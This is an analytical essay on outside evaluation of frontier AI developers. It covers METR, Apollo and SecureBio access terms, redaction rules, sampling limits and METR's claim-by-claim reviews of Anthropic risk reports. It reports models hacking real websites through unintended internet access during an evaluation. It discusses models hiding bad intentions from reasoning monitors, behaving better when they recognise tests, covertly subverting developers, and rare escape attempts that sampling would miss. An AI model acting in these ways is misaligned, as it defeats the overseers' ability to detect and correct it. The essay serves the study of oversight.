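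Evaluators often learn from interviews which logs to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". If the company picks the interviewees, the evaluator may hear only a more detailed version of the official account.

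A review lasting only a few days can establish that something happened, but it is weak evidence that nothing else did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two of them from METR, two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their view had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

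In return for access, developers reasonably ask evaluators to protect what they see. The policy that METR (2026) described in February sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This prevents their colleagues from checking the work. But attacks do happen. In an August update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. If an evaluator's security isn't credible, the developer has a good reason to withhold its most sensitive information, which may be the information most important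 to the review.

A developer's right to redact the evaluator's report limits how much of the evidence readers can check. The contract should list the grounds for redaction, because a general right to remove anything confidential covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. It should also let the evaluator describe what was removed and how much it mattered.

If publication requires the developer's approval, readers may never see the evaluator's conclusion. The reviews that are published will also give a misleading picture overall. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, of which six are favourable, and blocks three of the four critical ones. The public then sees seven reviews, of which 86% are favourable, compared with 60% of those commissioned.

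### Matching the conclusion to the access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can trust an audit's conclusions. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, the auditor sees more of the company and takes less on trust. AAL-4 is continuous verification, designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

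The earlier example of a company that promises to investigate every safety alert within 24 hours shows why the levels matter. An auditor who reads only the policy and the company's own statistics can conclude only that she saw nothing to contradict the promise. If she draws 300 alerts at random from the logs and finds that staff investigated all of them on time, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all alerts were late. But this assumes that the logs are genuine. To rule out edited timestamps, she would need records that the company could not alter.

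The scale should stop companies from presenting a quick, favourable look as a deep audit. But a single level for a whole review could hide large differences in what the evaluator saw. An evaluator might have every record from one training run and almost nothing on how the company protects its models from theft. Giving a level for each conclusion would be more informative.

### The pledges of September 2026

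The current agreements go back to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on September 12, 2026. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (passage reprinted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. He compared them to supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company that day.

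OpenAI's principles, published ten days later, were more guarded. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors could challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* says access would be proportionate and would respect legal, security and intellectual property limits. An employee's access has limits too, but "proportionate" leaves a lot of room to give an evaluator less access than an employee gets.

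On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". As OpenAI describes it, the accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledges. A company could probably comply by hiring someone to review its documents for a few weeks, without having an outsider work inside the company.

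### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Negotiations were difficult at first. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On October 14 METR published its own conditions. According to CNA, METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For assessments of unreleased models, it wanted evaluators ideally to have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

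Anthropic announced its agreement the next day. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

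METR's place is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | Nobody announced |
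| 3 | Access close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This arrangement meets much of what METR had asked for the day before, but encouraging employees to talk is a weaker commitment than guaranteeing them a private conversation.

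The agreement comes fairly close to Amodei's pledge but leaves some important gaps. He wrote about assessing training processes, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to see the architecture could struggle to judge, for example, whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Biological weapons are a larger gap. METR lacks expertise in biology, so SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, but at the lowest tier. Anthropic could therefore keep the public from reading an outside view of one of its most serious risks. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

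In September, before the terms were public, Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A minimum term that Anthropic could not end early would address part of this objection, and a legal right of access would address more of it.

METR's two publications of November 5 do not show how the new terms work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a project that began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it, according to the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Under that project's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was subject to the same broad redaction clause. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and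 whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The new categories should leave more for readers to check. Anthropic said the November cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is not among the examples reported in October, which were customer data, legal privilege and architecture. METR's first report from inside the company should show whether the categories are as narrow as they sound.

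### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor | Main question | Announced scope and limits |
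|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and data; approved staff |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its tests missed? How well do its monitors work? | Samples of checkpoints and records from that run; less than METR had proposed |
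| Transluce | What do OpenAI's alignment tests after initial training miss? | Approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work is useful, but it mostly fits the Frontier Model Forum's category of supplementation, in which an outsider lends the developer expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked much like contract work. (He is the blogger referred to earlier as thezvi.)

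METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected run and the agreed access. It might discover that this run rewarded a model for deceiving its developers, but it could not conclude from that evidence that OpenAI's other runs were free of the problem.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. It will publish two reports, with a list of questions it could not assess.

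Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to Mother Jones, the agreement also lets OpenAI withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. These grounds are broad, because much of the evidence about how training shapes a model's behaviour is also intellectual property.

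Under the more unusual attestation rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If Apollo was not allowed to see those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what happened. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could write that it could not settle a point relevant to whether models had attempted subversion, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

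There is a decent case for this rule, since employees misremember things and a casual remark should be checked before it is published as fact. A formal attestation also makes the company answerable for a statement that an engineer might later take back. But the rule gives OpenAI control over facts that only its staff know, and a request for attestation may reveal that someone has talked. It would be fairer to let Apollo publish an account labelled as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's reply beside it.

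#### How far this is from employee-like access

Outside assessors may not be as free to question a developer's staff as its own employees are. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the outside team in many cases.

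OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He seems right on both counts. The agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement without mentioning Altman's commitment. They may well produce valuable findings, but the access they give assessors is not employee-like.

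They also fall short of what Apollo called for in September, when it wrote that meaningful external testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Accepting less gives Apollo evidence it would otherwise never see, but it also lets OpenAI advertise an independent assessment, so Apollo's list of unanswered questions needs to be prominent.

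### Can employees speak to evaluators?

The three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, the month before it announced the agreements, all worked on safety. The company said they had breached its information policies, while two of them believed they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators. Boise State Public Radio reports that all three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

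One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

An outsider would need to know what the employees shared, who received it and what OpenAI had authorised to decide between the two accounts, and none of that is public. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company can cooperate with evaluators and still punish someone who gives them material outside the agreed scope. The employees may also have done what an effective review required.

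A technical contact such as Korbak shares sensitive information with outsiders as part of the job, so the contract should specify what he may share without asking permission. It should also protect anyone who answers an evaluator's questions in good faith, even if the answer turns out to fall outside the agreed scope.

If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches the team with a concern, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who is afraid of her managers will probably say nothing. The private interviews METR asked for would help, particularly if the evaluator chose the interviewees and spoke to enough people, say 30, to make it harder for managers to guess who had raised a concern.

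### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is serious, because that would increase the risk the review is meant to measure. Evaluators who have seen one company's training methods will also still know them when they work with another, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

These reasons justify limits on publication better than limits on what the evaluator may see. A company can keep its documents on its own laptops, in its own offices, and require the evaluator to sign a confidentiality agreement. It can also ask the evaluator to use separate teams for rival companies, or to make staff wait before moving from work at one company to work at its rival. OpenAI's protocols already cover secure on-site work, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. With those protections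 in place, a company adds little security by choosing whom the evaluator interviews.

The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. The contract therefore needs a quick way to settle disputes. An outside arbitrator who can read the full text would be better than a committee of the developer's executives, who have an interest in the outcome.

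A company that has its lawyers run every investigation of an incident may be able to claim legal privilege over the findings and keep them from the evaluator. A company facing a lawsuit has more reason to do this, and California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement. A contract can respect the lawyers' advice and still guarantee the evaluator access to the underlying logs and other records.

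### Can six people cover a large laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He would rather have METR inside Anthropic than not, but pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access gives them.

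METR's previous project gives a rough idea of what the team could do. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post. That is about 28 person-weeks to answer one difficult question. Six people working 46 weeks a year could answer about ten questions of that size. Anthropic's June proposal would require reviews of four risks twice a year, or eight questions. On this estimate, the team could just about manage a full review of each risk report if other specialists helped with biology. It would have little time left to investigate incidents or check that the company was keeping its other commitments, both of which Amodei's pledge included.

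Krell also warned against treating an auditor's partial look as assurance. But a small team can learn a lot about a large system from a random sample, as with the 300 alerts, as long as the evaluator, not the company, draws it. The right to choose the sample may therefore help an evaluator more than several extra staff would.

Sampling is much worse at finding a rare event. If a model tried to escape its controls once and the evidence is in one of 100,000 logs, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Automated searches can help if the evaluator knows what to look for. Otherwise she may have to rely on an employee who noticed something strange and feels safe enough to mention it.

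## Reviewing a risk report claim by claim

In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It also concluded that Anthropic's February report had not shown this. Both judgements appear in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR could separate them because it judged the section claim by claim. Its procedure amounts to six steps:

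1. Find the claims that the conclusion depends on.
2. Trace each claim back to its evidence.
3. Rate the information and the reasoning separately.
4. Look for evidence outside the report.
5. Grade each problem by whether it could change the conclusion.
6. Exchange drafts with the developer, and keep a record of what changed.

### Finding the claims that matter

Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long, and most sentences in a report of that length could be wrong without affecting any rating. A reviewer can find the important ones by working backwards from the conclusion. She lists what a reader would have to believe to accept it, then checks whether the conclusion would still hold without each belief.

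The February section on automated research addressed the danger that AI takes over research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it thought models would probably automate AI research first. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, so the model was not close to automating AI research and the risk was very low.

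METR picked out five claims, none of which Anthropic had marked as special. In the updated version of its review, it rated them as follows:

| Claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
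| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

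In the second row, METR accepted Anthropic's premise about the model and its conclusion about the risk, but was unsure that the conclusion followed from the premise.

One reason is that AI can be dangerous without fully automating research. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, AI progress could still become much faster. Anthropic's argument did not address that case, which became the subject of METR's assessment in November. The other reason is that METR wanted Anthropic to justify its proxy by arguing that AI research would be automated before weapons research and comparing the evidence across fields. METR thought that order was probably right.

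Missing claims like these are easy to overlook because there is no sentence to disagree with. Comparing a report with its previous edition can help. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage stated its assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR objected that the new edition should have stated this too. If the assumption were false, Anthropic would have a much weaker case that its models were unlikely to sabotage research at other companies.

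### Tracing the evidence: a survey of 16 people

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

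Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of what happened afterwards. These showed that five of the 16 respondents had at first given answers that pointed towards higher risk. Three said the replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

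One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the replacement less likely than not, including four who said so after a follow-up, and that a sixteenth did not say.

Following up only on the worrying answers is a poor way to correct a survey, even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose two of the five who said yes had misread the question, and so had two of the 11 who said no. Anthropic would find only the first two mistakes, so the corrected result would look safer than the staff's real views. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured the five, but it had only summaries, and it rated this a minor issue.

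The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so no number of such answers could establish that the chance was very low.

The survey's wording may also have nudged staff, who could tell which answer would be convenient for the company. Anthropic put "ASL 4", its name for a stricter level of safeguards, in the survey's title and told staff at the start that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether that level applied. It also placed the key question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

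METR also doubted that employees can judge this sort of thing well, partly because of its own research. In a 2025 trial, it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

#### What 16 answers could show

The following calculation is an illustration, not METR's. Suppose that the 16 people were a random sample of Anthropic's staff and all of them answered no. If a share *p* of all staff would answer yes, the chance of drawing 16 people who all answer no is (1 − *p*)^16. This falls to 5% when

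*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

Even if everyone surveyed had answered no, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all staff who would answer yes would be about 17%. If the missing answer was a yes, that limit rises to about 26%. Anthropic would need about 300 people, all answering no, to lower the limit to 1%.

The 17% is an upper limit on the share of employees who might think the model could replace a researcher. Employees could be mistaken either way, so it is not the probability that the model could replace one, and still less the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic did not describe the 16 as a random sample, so the true share could be higher than 17%.

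The survey's main problem was its coarse answer options, which a larger sample would not have fixed. If every employee thought the chance was 40%, all of them would tick the lowest box, and Anthropic could report a unanimous no. METR accordingly called the answer options a significant issue and the sample size a minor one.

METR recommended letting staff answer with any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1%". It also recommended neutral wording, more participants and a description of how much each participant had used the model. It suggested evidence that does not depend on opinion, such as how efficient the company's algorithms are becoming and how much it spends on the inputs to AI research.

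### Rating information and reasoning separately

METR rates information by asking whether the developer explained its evidence clearly, and whether it could easily have cleared up any ambiguity by sharing more. It rates reasoning by asking whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the developer's level of confidence is appropriate. It then says whether it agrees with the claim.

The survey failed both tests. Counting a missing answer as a no was an information problem, which Anthropic could fix by rewriting a sentence. Treating "less than 50%" as support for "very low" was a reasoning problem, and fixing it would take a new survey or better evidence of another kind. If reviewers gave the survey a single mark, readers couldn't tell these problems apart, and a developer could raise its mark by fixing only the easier one.

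METR also reviews the developer's redactions. It checks what kind of material the developer removed, whether the stated reasons are fair, whether the developer struck a reasonable balance with the public interest, and whether any redaction is material to METR's disagreements. In March it examined five redacted passages, four of which Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property. One of those four contained no intellectual property, though METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. None of the redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

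The section on automated research relied on a lot of unpublished evidence, including the survey itself. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in that section, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. The table's good ratings for information therefore apply to how Anthropic presented its evidence, not to how much of it the public could see.

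### Looking outside the report

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that was not in the report. METR had run its own tests of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and it considered early results from another test, MirrorCode. By the time METR finished its review, the public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately sent METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. This helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

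The Frontier Model Forum warns reviewers against treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. In this case, the lack of reports that the model has automated researchers' work is some evidence that it can't, because many researchers had access to it and good reason to try. If one of them had succeeded, others would probably have heard about it. The same argument is weaker for sabotage, because successful sabotage might go unnoticed. In its March review of sabotage risk, METR also gave some weight to several weeks of uneventful public use, which seems harder to justify.

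A larger drawback is that this kind of evidence becomes available only after release, so a reviewer advising on whether to release Opus 4.6 would not have had it. If the company never releases a model, the evidence may never become available. The August report disclosed such a model, Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released. A reviewer of an internal model has to rely much more on the developer's own evidence, which METR thought inadequate in February.

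Outside evidence can also count against a developer. In the August report, Anthropic argued partly that its monitoring would reveal widespread misbehavior by a model. The blogger thezvi needed no inside access to compare this claim with Anthropic's disclosure that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had found out only through a retrospective search, prompted by events at OpenAI. That is a good reason to ask for evidence that the monitoring would catch a more serious problem, though it doesn't prove that the monitoring would miss one.

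### Grading each problem

METR sorts its objections into three grades:

- **Minor:** very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant:** creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion.
- **Critical:** likely to affect the key conclusion.

The grades help readers see that the "<50%" option matters more than the survey's title. They also discourage reviewers from burying a serious objection in a list of small ones.

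But the grades can mislead. METR found no critical issues in the February section, even though it thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It explained that without evidence from outside the report, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply it. The grades therefore depend partly on what METR knew from other sources. A regulator who only counted critical issues might assume that Anthropic had made its case.

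Reviews would be clearer if they gave each problem two grades, one for how much it weakens the developer's argument and one for whether it changes the reviewer's own conclusion. The "<50%" option would score high on the first and low on the second. Readers could then tell a sound report from a poor one whose conclusion happened to be right.

The same evidence can deserve different grades in different reports. Anthropic had also used the staff survey in its sabotage report, as one part of a longer argument. In March, METR treated the overstated result there as a minor issue, though it criticised Anthropic for relying on such a small survey to limit its estimate of the model's abilities. The survey was the main evidence in the section on automated research, and METR rated its use there as a significant issue.

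### Exchanging drafts

The review of the section on automated research took nine weeks:

- **March 6:** Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with further evidence. The team could discuss it with Anthropic staff on Slack.
- **March 25:** METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements.
- **April 14:** METR sent a draft review.
- **April 27:** METR sent two finished versions, one of the report as it stood and one that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.
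- **May 8:** METR published both.

Nine weeks is about a third of the interval between reports under Anthropic's June proposal. Even at this pace, the review was partly out of date when it appeared, because neither it nor the section covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model.

Exchanging drafts lets a developer correct the reviewer's mistakes and its own. In the original review, METR rated the miscounted answer as a significant problem with the information. It also noted that Anthropic had asked staff about "modest" improvements to the model's tools but left that word out of its report, which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to fix both, so it dropped them from the updated review.

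In the updated review, METR therefore reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. That review assesses changes that METR was still expecting, and it doesn't give readers the full history. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original. This was good advice, because anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report needs to know how accurate the section was without METR's help, rather than just how good it could become with it.

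Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the pilot arrangement, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, and readers can't detect that. It is somewhat reassuring that METR's review was still critical. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings under their October agreement.

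### How the other reviews compare

METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports, both about sabotage:

| Published | Models | Time taken | Changes after exchanging drafts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Ten weeks | From 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Four weeks | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
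| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 (automated research) | Nine weeks | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

These counts measure quality poorly, because METR can add new issues while a developer fixes old ones, and because METR decides how to divide a problem into issues. But they show that all three reports improved, or were about to improve, because an outsider read the drafts. Anthropic (2025) described the first review as a pilot of a possible future accountability process.

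#### October 2025: checking the company's assumptions

For the first review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that it had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic monitors that reasoning for bad intentions, and such penalties could teach a model to hide them.

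Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check that they gave the same account. By the time it published, it had interviewed one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a very small check on a long list of assumptions. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

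#### March 2026: answers given in private

In the March review, METR labelled the issues it had dropped because of something Anthropic told it privately. This is useful because it shows readers where the published report is weaker than the evidence behind METR's judgement.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it then said that the experiments behind this claim had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's performance. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

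METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests as artificial and behave better in them than it otherwise would. Partly for this reason, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals during testing. METR still agreed with the overall rating because it accepted other parts of the argument, such as the limits on what the model could do under Anthropic's monitoring. As in May, readers would have learned little from the overall rating without the ratings of individual claims.

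#### SecureBio and biological weapons

SecureBio has piloted the same kind of review on Anthropic's assessments of chemical and biological weapons. Under its published rules for model assessments, SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, keeps some of its test questions private and discloses any funding. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information, but not results they dislike. Its current terms with Anthropic are weaker than that last rule, since Anthropic must approve publication.

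*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside review of a later model based only on public evidence, shows the value of inside access. It agreed that the model probably could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It also found that Anthropic relied heavily on the judgement of a few specialists, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. It estimated that human participants in one test of designing RNA sequences had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model's score might understate its ability.

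An outsider can find out a lot from the published methods alone. But the reviewers could not be sure whether the model would have done better with a larger budget, and they could not read the experts' feedback. They cited SecureBio's report on an Anthropic risk report, which describes a better minimum standard in which the reviewer gets both the private data behind the decision, in full, and answers to follow-up questions.

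### When Anthropic's own policy requires a review

Anthropic arranged METR's May review voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review only in the narrow cases described earlier. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one only since April 29, 2026, when it also gained the power to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Otherwise, the requirement depends on the threshold for automated research, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar, and on whether Anthropic itself considers a report's redactions significant.

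Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold that triggers external review, and in February it relied mainly on the staff survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation. If the survey had been wrong, the policy might not have required the outside review that could have found the error. Requiring external review of every report, as Anthropic proposed for legislators in June, would avoid this problem.

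When Anthropic published its August report, the trust had not asked for an external review, according to thezvi and The Next Web. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not doubled its pace, so it considered its models below the threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

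Outsiders later reviewed parts of the report. METR published its review of the section on automated research in November, 12 weeks after the report came out, and SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological chapter. Neither review covers the misalignment section, where Anthropic raised its rating and its staff seem to have disagreed most.

That disagreement became public through a review by one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The check took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model's review found the section candid overall, but said that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was especially informative about alignment. It also revealed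 that senior people had argued for and against raising the rating.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, but did not rewrite the section to address them. Searching a company's records this way requires few resources and could give an outside reviewer good leads. But it can't replace an independent evaluator, because Anthropic trained the model, chose which records it could read and asked it to judge evidence about models like itself.

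### Is the science too immature for such verdicts?

Some people would object that the science of evaluating AI models is too young for anyone to review a risk report properly, and that an official verdict would only make a guess look scientific. Developers' tests become too easy within months, and models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. Anthropic itself wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic says that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and warns that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment.

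The objection conflates judging whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion with predicting what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested. Prediction is much harder, and the immaturity of the science affects it far more.

METR did not need advanced science to see that it is a mistake to count a missing answer as a no, to treat "less than 50%" as "very low", or to assume that AI could speed up research only by fully automating it. These would still be mistakes if the tests were better. Other judgements depend on the state of the science, such as how much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the results. A reviewer can say she is uncertain about those, as METR did in March.

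The objection is strongest against the final rating of risk. When METR agreed that the risk was very low, it was judging a model's abilities from incomplete evidence, and another competent reviewer could have disagreed. But if the science is too immature for METR to judge whether "very low" is right, it is also too immature for Anthropic to be confident in that rating. In that case, both should state more uncertainty, and the reviewer should say whether the developer has stated enough.

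Checking only a report's reasoning can miss errors, because a valid argument can start from a false premise. A reviewer could have found no flaw in the reasoning in the biological weapons section of Anthropic's February report and still have missed the gap in classifier coverage on the contractor platforms, unless someone checked where the classifiers were running.

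## Stating disagreement in public

METR agreed with the automated-research section of Anthropic's August 2026 report that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, while Anthropic had said they hadn't. A headline saying simply that METR "agreed" or "disagreed" with Anthropic would have been half wrong. Evaluators need wording that is hard to misread and a way of publishing it that the developer can't delay or soften.

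### Four verdicts

An evaluator can reach one of four verdicts on any claim in a risk report:

- **Agree.** The claim is right and the developer has supported it.
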